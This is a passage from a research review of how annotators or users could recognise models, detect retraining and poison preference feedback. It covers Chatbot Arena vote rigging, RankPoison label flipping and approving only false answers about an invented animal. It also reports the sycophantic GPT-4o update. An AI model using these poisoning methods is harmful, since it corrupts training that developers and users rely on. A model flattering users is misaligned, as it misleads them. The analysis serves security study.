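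Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested identification on ordinary prompts from Chatbot Arena users, which the attacker had not chosen. For seven models with downloadable weights, they ran each candidate over the observed answer and calculated the average log-probability that it assigned to the text:

(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | prompt, tokens before t)

Here T is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. The candidate with the highest average is the most likely author. To test this, Fleisig and colleagues took 200 answers, a quarter of them written by a target model, and ranked them by how likely the target was to have written them. For every target model except one, which came slightly below, more than 80% of the top-ranked answers were its own. The first 30 tokens of an answer were often enough to identify its author.

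Companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights don't usually provide these probabilities for an arbitrary text. For three such models, Fleisig and colleagues instead generated one new answer to each prompt and measured how closely its characters matched the observed answer. Only 40% to 50% of their best guesses were right, against 25% for guessing at random. Accuracy may be lower here partly because the comparison method is crude, since one new answer shows little of the range of what a model might write. Even so, this condition is closer to the position of a labeller, who sees text but no probabilities.

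### Votes needed to move a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to its users' votes, so an attacker who recognises a model can raise its ranking by voting for it whenever it appears. Huang and colleagues simulated this on about 1.7 million historical votes, assuming the attacker identified the target correctly 95% of the time and abstained when it seemed to be absent. The table shows some of their estimates.

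| Simulated change in rank | Dishonest votes | Comparisons the attacker had to request |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many comparisons because the site chooses the models at random. With 190 models on offer, a given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons.

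Min and colleagues found a way to use votes on comparisons that don't include the target model. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank. If the target sits just behind a rival, a vote for a weak model over that rival lowers the rival's score and may let the target pass. In a simulation with 20,000 new votes, where the attacker knew which models were being compared, manipulating only the votes on the target's comparisons raised models by four places on average, while manipulating every vote raised them by about ten. Some models climbed after only hundreds of manipulated votes.

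The attack was weaker, but still worked, when the attacker could not always recognise the models. When recognition failed in 10% of comparisons, the gain was eight places. When it failed in half, the two versions of the attack gained four and six places. Fleisig and colleagues later tested a rule that depends even less on identification, in which the attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise for the answer that seems worse. Adding up to 10,000 such votes to a dataset of about 100,000 moved some models up by 15 places, assuming that the attacker could recognise the target.

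An attacker who controls the prompts may not need to recognise which model wrote a response. Fleisig and colleagues raised a model from 33rd place to 18th by adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well relative to other models. The added votes were copies of real ones, so each could have been honest.

These vote counts don't carry over to training. A leaderboard vote changes a model's score, while a label in a preference-collection loop changes how the model behaves, and the two effects may not be similar in size. For labellers, the more relevant results are the accuracy of identification and the finding that attackers can use imperfect guesses.

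### Countermeasures on Chatbot Arena

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without any protection, nearly all of it for training the detector. Chatbot Arena already had some defences, including bot detection and rate limits on users' activity. Its operators told the researchers that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Huang and colleagues worked with the operators on more defences, such as logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Logins and rate limits together force an attacker to obtain more accounts.

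Another proposal is to reject prompts that someone has used before. An attacker whose detector works for only one prompt would then have to build a new one for each comparison, at about $2.20 each. The 18,000 comparisons needed to move a model from fifth place to fourth would cost nearly $40,000. Min and colleagues' classifier undermines this defence because it works on new prompts without retraining.

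Huang and colleagues also tested a statistical check that flags accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random on comparisons without the target model, but missed those who consulted the public leaderboard and voted for the higher-ranked model, which ordinary users would probably choose too. Adding random noise to the published scores made attackers who relied on them easier to detect, but also made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

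Min and colleagues tested three defences and found weaknesses in each. The first suspended accounts that cast the same vote 100 times in a row. It removed about 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target model was absent, but an attacker can avoid it by casting random votes. The second, a statistical check, detected one version of their attack, but when the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. The third discarded votes that contradicted the historical record, such as a win for a model that usually loses to its opponent. Even at the strictest setting they tried, attacks that used every comparison still moved the target up six or seven places.

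### Guessing the identity of unreleased models

Developers sometimes let the public use an unreleased model without naming its maker, which leaves outsiders to guess who built it. In March 2026, a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. According to TVN24's *Potężny model wywołał poruszenie. Twórca ujawnia kulisy projektu*, a Polish article based on Reuters reporting, its answers described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025. The chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave the same date, and some developers suspected that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next model. One engineer considered its style of step-by-step reasoning the strongest clue because that is hard to hide. Another analyst disagreed, citing differences in how the model handled tokens.

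The sceptic was right. Hunter Alpha was an early test version of a model from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. A former DeepSeek researcher led the project, which may partly explain the resemblance.

*有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), describes a similar search for the maker of Ox Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. Users examined its error messages, phrasing habits and tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The most popular theory linked it to the GLM-5 models of the Chinese company Zhipu, which had not confirmed this when the article appeared on 24 August.

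OpenRouter's users could send as many prompts as they liked and inspect technical details that a labelling screen would not show. A side-by-side test gives voters less information. GeekPark reports that in one such test, a blind ranking on the evaluation site Artificial Analysis, an anonymous video model called HappyHorse rose to the top. Its identity became public a few days later, when Alibaba claimed it, and GeekPark does not report that voters had recognised it. Hunter Alpha is therefore the better test of outsiders' guesses, and it is a reason to be cautious about confident identifications based on style alone.

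### What close pairs reveal

The difference in quality between two answers also contains information about the model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and rated the difference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Over successive batches, the share of pairs in the lowest category rose sharply, while the share in the highest fell.

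Touvron and colleagues attribute the trend to the improving model, saying that annotators found it harder to choose between two answers as both became good. An annotator who stayed with the project could have noticed this without keeping a tally, because the job was getting harder. There is no evidence that any annotator drew conclusions from it.

Other changes during the project complicate the explanation. Meta asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and two answers to a difficult prompt may be equally bad. New annotators joined over time and may have used the scale differently. The average answer grew from about 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Even without these changes, an attacker could infer from a close pair only that the answers are similar in quality, and would have to read them to find out whether they are good.

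Pairs can also be close in one particular behaviour. If two answers come independently from the same policy and each has a probability p of recommending the *Harbour Post*, the chance that exactly one of them does so is

2p(1 - p)

At a rate of 6%, about 11 pairs in 100 differ in this way. At 50%, half do. At 94%, the figure is again about 11 in 100, because most pairs contain two recommendations. The pair-dependent rule applies only to pairs that differ, so this formula also gives the share of news prompts on which the attacker would use the rule.

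### Why the sample may misrepresent the policy

Touvron and colleagues drew the two answers in each pair from different model variants, to make the answers more varied. Anthropic's contractors also judged several versions at once. Whatever its value as a defence, this mixing makes a participant's estimates of the current policy less reliable. Suppose that six in 100 answers recommend the *Harbour Post*, but that 50 of the 100 come from the current policy and 50 from an older model that never mentions it. The current policy's rate is then about 12%, twice what the simple count suggests. Comparing the answers within each pair hardly helps to detect the mixing. In 50 pairs, a participant would expect six with exactly one recommendation if each pair contained one answer from each model, and between five and six if a single policy with a 6% rate had written everything.

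Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. A low temperature makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. The same checkpoint could therefore show a behaviour at different rates at different temperatures, and annotators would have no way to tell which temperature had produced a given answer.

Filtering can distort the count even more. Suppose that a contractor sees only the highest-scoring of 16 answers, as in part of Anthropic's project. If the policy recommends the *Harbour Post* 6% of the time and the reward model always favours a recommendation, the chance that the contractor sees one is

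1 - 0.94^16

or about 63%. If the reward model always prefers answers without a recommendation, the contractor will practically never see one. In both cases the policy is the same, and the contractor cannot separate its tendencies from those of the reward model.

Rare behaviours are difficult to measure even when the sample is clean. To show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 answers, a participant would have to read about 30,000 relevant answers without seeing it. At 300 answers a week, that would take almost two years. Someone with the weights could use the formula from Fleisig and colleagues to calculate the probability of a particular recommendation directly, but only for one exact wording of the many a model might use.

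## Detecting model updates and tracing them to one's own labels

To compare one checkpoint with the next, an attacker has to know when the developer replaced the model. Sometimes the attacker can learn this from an announcement or a published schedule, but otherwise they have to infer it from the model's answers. It is harder to find out whether their own labels contributed to the change.

### Retraining schedules

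In its 2022 project, Anthropic gave contractors new policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues had trained some of these policies on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, so a difference between two answers could come from the mixture rather than from the latest week of labels.

Meta collected its Llama 2 labels in 14 weekly batches, but Touvron and colleagues list only five successive RLHF versions of the model, about one for every three batches. An annotator who assumed that each batch brought a new model would often have been wrong. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, even less often. It released five major updates in the model's first year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

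Cursor's Composer, which learns from users' behaviour, changes much faster. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle uses billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint. Before releasing a new checkpoint, the company tests it for significant regressions with a set of evaluations that includes its own CursorBench.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. This speed keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so. The cycle can be this short because most interactions are short and users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit.

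Cursor also runs A/B tests, in which different users get different versions at the same time. In tests of improvements to Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. An individual user would probably not have noticed the first two changes. If half of all edits survived before the update and the 2.28% is a relative increase, the survival rate rose to 51.1%. By the standard formula below, a user would need to observe about 30,000 edits from each version to detect that reliably.

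Participants can learn some of these schedules from announcements. Anthropic's researchers could have mentioned new models on Slack when they announced new tasks. Cursor has published its five-hour figure while the loop is running, but the "Auto" setting looks the same when the checkpoint changes, so users know how often updates happen but not when each one does. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models, after failing to do so for an update in April 2025.

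Companies give more formal notice to customers who use a model through an API, which lets software send prompts and receive answers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares these notice periods. OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires most models, and about two weeks for previews. Google states no minimum for stable versions. The companies' documents give dates for product changes, such as replacing one named model with another, but not for drift in a version that stays available. Customers have to detect drift from the model's behaviour, as labellers do when nobody announces a new checkpoint.

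### Testing for a change in a behaviour rate

To compare two checkpoints, a participant counts how often a behaviour appears in answers from each. The number of answers they need from each checkpoint is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × (p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)) / (p1 - p2)^2

where p1 is the behaviour rate before the update and p2 the rate after it. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size if it did happen.

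Suppose that an update raises the share of answers recommending the invented *Harbour Post* from 2% to 6%. The formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016

or about 373 answers from each checkpoint. A participant who judges 40 pairs a day, an illustrative workload, reads 80 answers and needs just under five working days. The test therefore barely fits into a weekly round, and only if every prompt gives the model an opportunity to recommend a newspaper. If one prompt in 50 does, the same count takes 233 working days.

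The size of the change matters more than anything else, as the next table shows for the same workload.

| Behaviour rate before and after | Answers needed from each checkpoint | Working days per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,819 | 48 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,137 | 14 |
| 2% to 6% | 373 | 4.7 |
| 2% to 10% | 135 | 1.7 |

These figures are optimistic for someone who reads pairs, because the two answers in a pair aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.2, the test needs about 447 answers instead of 373, which takes more than five and a half days. At Cursor's fastest pace, one person couldn't realistically complete the test, because they would have to read 75 relevant answers an hour to finish before the next checkpoint arrived.

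An attacker can detect slow changes more easily over a longer period. If the rate rises by one percentage point a week, from 2% in the first week to 6% in the fifth, the attacker needs thousands of answers from each week to detect the change between neighbouring weeks, but only 373 from each to detect it between the first week and the fifth. The longer comparison lets the attacker learn that something changed during the project, but not which update was responsible.

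Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A project with 14 weekly checkpoints allows 13 comparisons of neighbouring weeks, and if each had an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about half. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test that examines answers one after another and keeps the risk of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the tester continues. Under certain conditions, the test will also eventually detect a real shift, but this does not help a labeller if the developer replaces the checkpoint before then.

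### Detecting silent changes through an API

An attacker may only want to know whether the model has changed at all, which can take fewer answers than measuring one behaviour. Researchers have developed such tests for customers who suspect a company has altered a model without telling them.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two batches of answers to the same prompts. The batches can come from a company's API and a trusted copy of the model, or from the same API on two dates. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. If both batches come from the same model, answers from different batches should match about as often as answers from the same batch. If they match less often, the tester can check whether chance could explain the difference by mixing the batches together, splitting them at random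 many times and counting how often a random split produces a difference as large.

With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, or 250 per batch, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were watermarks and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. Some of that training was on code, while the test prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages. Training on one subject had changed the answers on another, so detecting an update is weak evidence of what the developer trained on.

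In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 versions of Meta's Llama models offered by commercial services as different from the weights Meta had released.

Smaller updates are harder to catch from text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers average several readings from each date before comparing dates. They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some of which differed from the original by one step of fine-tuning.

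They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a test ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing, and needed only 10 one-token replies per date. The researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints (specific models offered by specific companies) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities, as 23% of those the researchers could reach did.

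A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), removes that requirement. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of an answer. At the lowest temperature setting, a model normally begins with the same token every time, but on a border input it sometimes begins with one of the two and sometimes with the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model produces only one of them.

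The tester first samples each border input 50 times to record which tokens appear. To check for an update, the tester samples each one three more times. If the model has not changed and the tie is exact, all three samples show the same token a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5^3), so one input is not enough. With five inputs, the chance that this happens for all of them is 0.25^5, or about one in a thousand. With five inputs and three samples of each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 over a range of changes, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning.

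In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring service that also works from answers alone and accumulates evidence over repeated checks.

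Customers with access to a trusted copy of the model can also test the API against it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one API answer per prompt with answers from the copy. According to *DiFR* (2025), the copy typically supplies 100 answers per prompt as well as its token probabilities.

Few of these methods would work on a labelling screen, because it doesn't show log-probabilities and an annotator judging an unreleased checkpoint has no trusted copy of it. Border inputs require the lowest temperature, at which the two answers in a pair would often be identical, giving annotators nothing to compare. Model equality testing is the most realistic option for contractors who write their own prompts. At 80 answers a day, collecting 250 answers takes just over three days, but the contractor would have to submit each of the 25 prompts five times per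 round, and Bai and colleagues generally discouraged repetition. If the developer varied the temperature or mixed several models, as Meta did, either practice could also look like an update in the test.

A deployment user is better placed if the company sells the same checkpoint through an API. The user can then run the test there and give ratings in the product.

### Changes without retraining

Even reliably detecting a change does not establish that the developer retrained the model. The log-probability method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. These went undetected for weeks, although at their worst they affected 16% of requests to one model. They also mention three incidents in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered system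 prompts, the standing instructions a company adds before a user's message. An attacker tracking Grok's behaviour would have seen a sudden change each time, even though there had been no new training.

Chatbots that search the web can also change their answers because the news has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots to score the same items repeatedly. Every model's scores changed between one day and the next, most likely because the items appeared in a different order. Over 25 days, four systems' scores changed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 by which they differed from other models' scores on the same day. If a labeller sees responses from several models, a change in the mix could therefore look larger than 25 days of drift in one model.

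### Whether one's own labels caused the change

Even if the attacker has counted carefully and the rate of *Harbour Post* recommendations really did rise from 2% to 6% after a week of dishonest labels, several things other than those labels could explain the rise.

The attacker would supply only a small share of the labels. At 40 pairs a day, they would judge 200 in a working week. Anthropic's loop collected about 4,400 comparisons a week, so the attacker would have supplied 4.5% of the new ones. The researchers added these to about 96,000 older helpfulness comparisons, which reduces the attacker's share in the first week to 0.2%. Most of the 200 labels would also be irrelevant, because at a behaviour rate of 2%, only about eight pairs would contain exactly one recommendation, even if every prompt asked about news.

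Eight labels could still matter if they were the only ones on the subject. An invented newspaper helps the attacker because no honest annotator has a reason to reward mentions of it. The attacker would have much more trouble isolating their own influence on a behaviour that many people reward, such as a friendly tone. However, if other annotators prefer answers that name a specific newspaper, the model may name newspapers more often, including the *Harbour Post*.

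Developers also change the rest of the training data and the training method. For Llama 2, Meta combined its own 1.4 million comparisons with about 1.5 million from public datasets. It trained the third RLHF version only on answers sampled from the second, and that version was worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta reversed the decline by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. An annotator who had been rating rhymes low for weeks could have mistaken the decline for the effect of their own labels.

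Developers do not train on every label they collect. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. It also excluded any comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer over a safe one. An attacker who submitted such comparisons might have wrongly attributed a later change in the model's safety behaviour to them.

The delay between a label and its effect also varies. A label given to Anthropic could influence the following week's model, one given to Meta might wait for several batches, and one given to Cursor can take effect within hours. An attacker who does not know the delay can match almost any change to something they did earlier.

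Release gates, the checks that a checkpoint must pass before deployment, make it harder for an attacker to tell whether their labels had an effect. Cursor releases a checkpoint only if its evaluations look good. OpenAI uses automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety checks and small A/B tests. If an attacker sees no change, their labels may have failed, or they may have changed the model so much that the developer rejected the checkpoint. During an A/B test, the attacker may also be in the group that still has the old model.

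The attacker could rule out some of these explanations by inventing a second newspaper as a control, leaving it alone and comparing the two rates over time. A general shift towards naming newspapers should raise both rates, while the attacker's labels should mainly raise the first. The same answers can be used for both counts, but the comparison is noisier. If the second newspaper stays at 2%, the attacker needs between 550 and 600 answers per checkpoint, or about seven working days at the earlier pace, which is too long for a weekly round. The control also wouldn't rule out that an accomplice, or another attacker with the same target, had caused the rise.

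### Inferring training data from a model

Privacy research addresses the similar problem of how much a model reveals about its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker with access to a model tries to find out whether a particular example was in that data. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that attacks on ordinary language model training mostly exploit the model's greater fluency on text it has seen. The attacker checks whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability.

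*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) extends these attacks to preference data with PREMIA, a method that compares the model with a reference model. The paper argues that DPO tends to overfit the preference data, which leaves DPO models more exposed than those trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a separate reward model. It presents PREMIA as an optimistic attack that gives a practical upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, so a labeller should expect to learn less than PREMIA reveals.

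Reinforcement learning may leave even fainter traces when no training example contains the answer the model should write. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) tested training in which an automatic check rewards correct answers to mathematics problems. It placed 64 test problems among 640 training prompts and kept another 64 out for comparison. Attacks that used the probability of the reference answers found little signal. After training, however, the model solved 17% of the problems it had practised and 8.8% of the others. The 95% interval for this gap ran from about 1 to 16 percentage points, so the evidence is weak even with 128 problems and known correct answers.

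Preference training through a reward model is similar in that the policy learns from scores rather than copying the labelled answers directly. That fits the finding about DPO and PPO, although the mathematics experiment did not test preference labels.

An attacker can learn more about the training data with access to a model both before and after an update. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) studies a "snapshot attacker", who queries two versions of a language model to try to recover the training data added between them. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that two snapshots could leak more than the updated model alone. Its attacker used changes in the models' confidence scores to infer which records had changed and how. Its experiments used small models trained on tabular data, so the size of the effect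 may not carry over to language models.

An annotator is in a much weaker position than these attackers. The snapshot attacker can ask both versions the same question, but once the developer replaces the old checkpoint, an annotator has only the answers they saved from it. The attacker in the 2023 study reads confidence scores directly, while an annotator would have to estimate comparable probabilities from hundreds of samples.

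Annotators know exactly which examples they submitted, which gives them one advantage. But even proof that an example was in the training data would not show that its label caused a change in the model's behaviour, which might have happened for some other reason.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT users quickly noticed a change that came partly from users' own ratings. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April that made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions.

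By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says that the rollback followed widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas.

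Users could notice this without keeping a tally. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 60%, the formula requires only about 11 answers from each version. Users could also compare their experiences online. OpenAI's own checks were less effective. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly" off, but the automated evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, so the company released it.

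OpenAI gave two accounts of the cause. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) described this as giving too much weight to immediate thumbs-up signals. The longer account, published on 2 May, was more cautious. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Its early assessment was that each change might have contributed, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

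A model update can match a user's ratings in both timing and direction even if those ratings made almost no difference to it. A user who gave a thumbs-up to every flattering answer in March would have seen the model become more flattering in late April, and OpenAI later confirmed that ratings had played a part. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If only 1% of them had rated one answer a week, that would have been five million ratings, and ten from one user would have been two in a million.

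OpenAI's decision to give ratings a new role in training may also have been the decisive change, rather than any change in what users were rating. Counting answers cannot distinguish these two causes. Someone counting flattering answers that week would have seen the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and then the old one again. Only the first of those three transitions involved newly trained weights, and the other two were attempts to undo that update.

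## How attackers could use what they observe

An attacker who can't tell whether their labels are working can keep submitting them. Researchers have tested several strategies that need only the prompt and the answers on the screen. There is much less evidence about strategies that depend on what the attacker saw in earlier rounds.

### Honest labels for the target behaviour

The online attack that Yang and colleagues published in 2025 uses the same labelling rule from beginning to end. It targets a learning algorithm that works out rewards from comparisons:

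1. The algorithm acts at random once and keeps the result as a fixed baseline.
2. When it tries a new behaviour, it asks people to compare that behaviour with the baseline many times.
3. It converts the new behaviour's share of wins into a reward, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning method uses these rewards to improve the policy.

The algorithm skips the comparisons if earlier results already determine the reward closely enough.

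The attacker intercepts every comparison but redraws only the results for behaviour that the attacker's target policy would not produce. In the redrawn results, that behaviour beats the baseline with probability

1/(1 + exp(r(baseline)))

This is the Bradley-Terry probability for a behaviour with a reward of zero. Everything except the target behaviour now appears worthless, so the target policy looks like the best available.

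Yang and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated agent that moves around an 11-by-11 grid. Moving right earns an average reward of 0.8 and moving down earns 0.2, but the attacker wants the agent always to move down. The baseline is a downward move. With honest labels, moving right beats the baseline in about 65% of comparisons. The attack reduces this to 45%, while downward moves still beat it half the time. Under attack, the agent learned to move down instead of right.

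The attacker has to recognise the target behaviour and know the baseline's reward, but does not need to know the current policy or how far training has progressed. The analysis also requires the baseline either to be target behaviour or to have a reward of exactly zero. Otherwise the false results would be inconsistent, because a baseline compared with itself should win half the time. If the baseline's reward is zero, the attacker can toss a coin for every behaviour outside the target.

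The attack also tapers off without any monitoring. As the policy moves towards the target, it produces fewer other behaviours, so the attacker has fewer results to falsify. In the grid experiment, the number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of behaviours the agent tried.

The least realistic assumption is that the attacker controls every comparison. Suppose that an attacker controls only a share q of the comparisons between moving right and the baseline, and that the rest are honest. Moving right then wins about

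0.65 - 0.20q

of the time. The attacker would need about 75% of the comparisons to bring this below one half. By voting against moving right every time, they could do it with about 23%, but such one-sided votes would be easier to notice.

The experiment did not involve a language model. In most preference-collection loops, both answers in a pair are new, so a labeller who wanted to copy the rule exactly would have to estimate the reward of a different competing answer each time.

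### Approving only the false answers

Hillel and colleagues used real language models to test a strategy available to deployment users. In one experiment, the attacker wanted a model to claim that an invented animal, the wag, exists. The attacker wrote prompts that led the model to claim this in some answers and deny it in others, then approved only the answers that claimed it.

A useful prompt resembles the questions the attacker wants to influence and makes the false answer reasonably likely but not certain. Approving an answer teaches a model little if the model already gives it every time. In tests of whether models would produce such a mixture of answers, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two much smaller open models, Qwen and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

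The researchers then trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the simulated attacker. They mainly used KTO, a training method that learns from single ratings such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Before training, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

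The effect was much weaker in some other conditions. The next table shows the share of answers that contained the false or insecure content. All the training sets were the same size and had the same proportion of attacker feedback.

| Target and training method | Multiple-choice tests | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, KTO | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Model reverted to its earlier answers |
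| False financial news, KTO | About 81%, up from 34% | Model reverted to its earlier answers |
| Insecure computer code, KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, DPO | About 11% | 5% |

Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to those for KTO, but 11% is far below 51%. The type of test also matters, because a model may pick a false statement from two options without ever volunteering it. A person who simply asked what a wag is would probably have received the original answer. In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the false content. Insecure code was an exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily strengthen a habit the model already has than overturn what it knows.

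Honest feedback from other users protected the model less than one might expect from its volume. With 100 attacker examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings on unrelated subjects don't push it back. The same reasoning would apply to the *Harbour Post*.

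The researchers simulated the feedback data by building logs with one false and one correct answer to each prompt and assigning the ratings an attacker would have given. They trained once on each dataset, so no attacker examined the new model and adjusted the next batch of ratings.

In a live loop, the attacker might have to adjust the prompts even if the rule for rating answers stayed the same. A prompt that produces the false answer about half the time in one round may produce it almost every time a few rounds later. The attacker could see this in the answers and switch to a prompt that still gives mixed results. The choice of prompts would then depend on earlier answers.

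### Favouring longer answers

An attacker may want to change a model's general habits instead of a single claim. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which would raise costs because companies commonly charge by the token. They compared two ways of choosing which labels to reverse.

The simpler method finds pairs in which the shorter answer won, picks 5% of them at random and reverses their labels. An annotator could do much the same from the screen by sometimes choosing the longer answer when the shorter one is better. The other method, RankPoison, chooses more carefully:

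1. It finds all pairs in which the shorter answer won.
2. It uses a reward model trained on honest labels to keep the pairs with the most similar scores, up to a quarter of the dataset. Reversing these does less damage to the rest of the model's training.
3. From those pairs, it reverses the ones with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The table compares the resulting models with one trained on honest labels.

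| Measure from Wang and colleagues | Honest labels | Random reversal | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the honest model's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Random reversal increased length almost half as much as RankPoison did, but it nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, which a developer would be more likely to notice. An annotator could imitate RankPoison by eye, reversing only close pairs with a large difference in length. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain without the reward model and access to the full dataset.

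Both methods are pair-dependent, meaning they do not change in response to the trained model. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that reversed labels only on questions containing the word "How". The resulting model gave longer answers than a model trained on the original labels to 70% of those questions, compared with 54% of others. An attacker can therefore confine much of the effect to one class of prompts by using a rule that is easy to apply to the text on the screen.

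### Changing tactics between rounds

Searches of a major preprint archive in October 2026 found no experiment in which an annotator adapted their labels over several rounds of language model training. Recent work on defences also assumes that the attack stays the same throughout training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves limits on the damage from any fixed set of reversed labels up to a given size. The strategies below, which depend on what happened in earlier rounds, are mostly hypothetical, though researchers have tested parts of some of them.

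An attacker with several goals could change targets once one behaviour has become common. Suppose a contractor writes 200 prompts a week, and 90% of answers about news already recommend the *Harbour Post*. If p is the share of answers that recommend the paper, 2p(1 - p) of pairs will contain exactly one recommendation. That is only 18% here, so 200 questions about news would produce about 36 pairs in which the contractor could favour the paper. If the model recommends an invented radio station in 20% of answers about radio, 200 questions about radio would produce about 64 such pairs.

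The contractor would need to estimate both behaviour rates, but a dozen answers on each subject would usually show which was higher. An annotator who works from a queue has less to gain from switching, because they can write both targets on the same card and apply whichever fits the prompt. The experiments by Hillel and colleagues and Wang and colleagues don't test the strategy, because each attack keeps the same target throughout.

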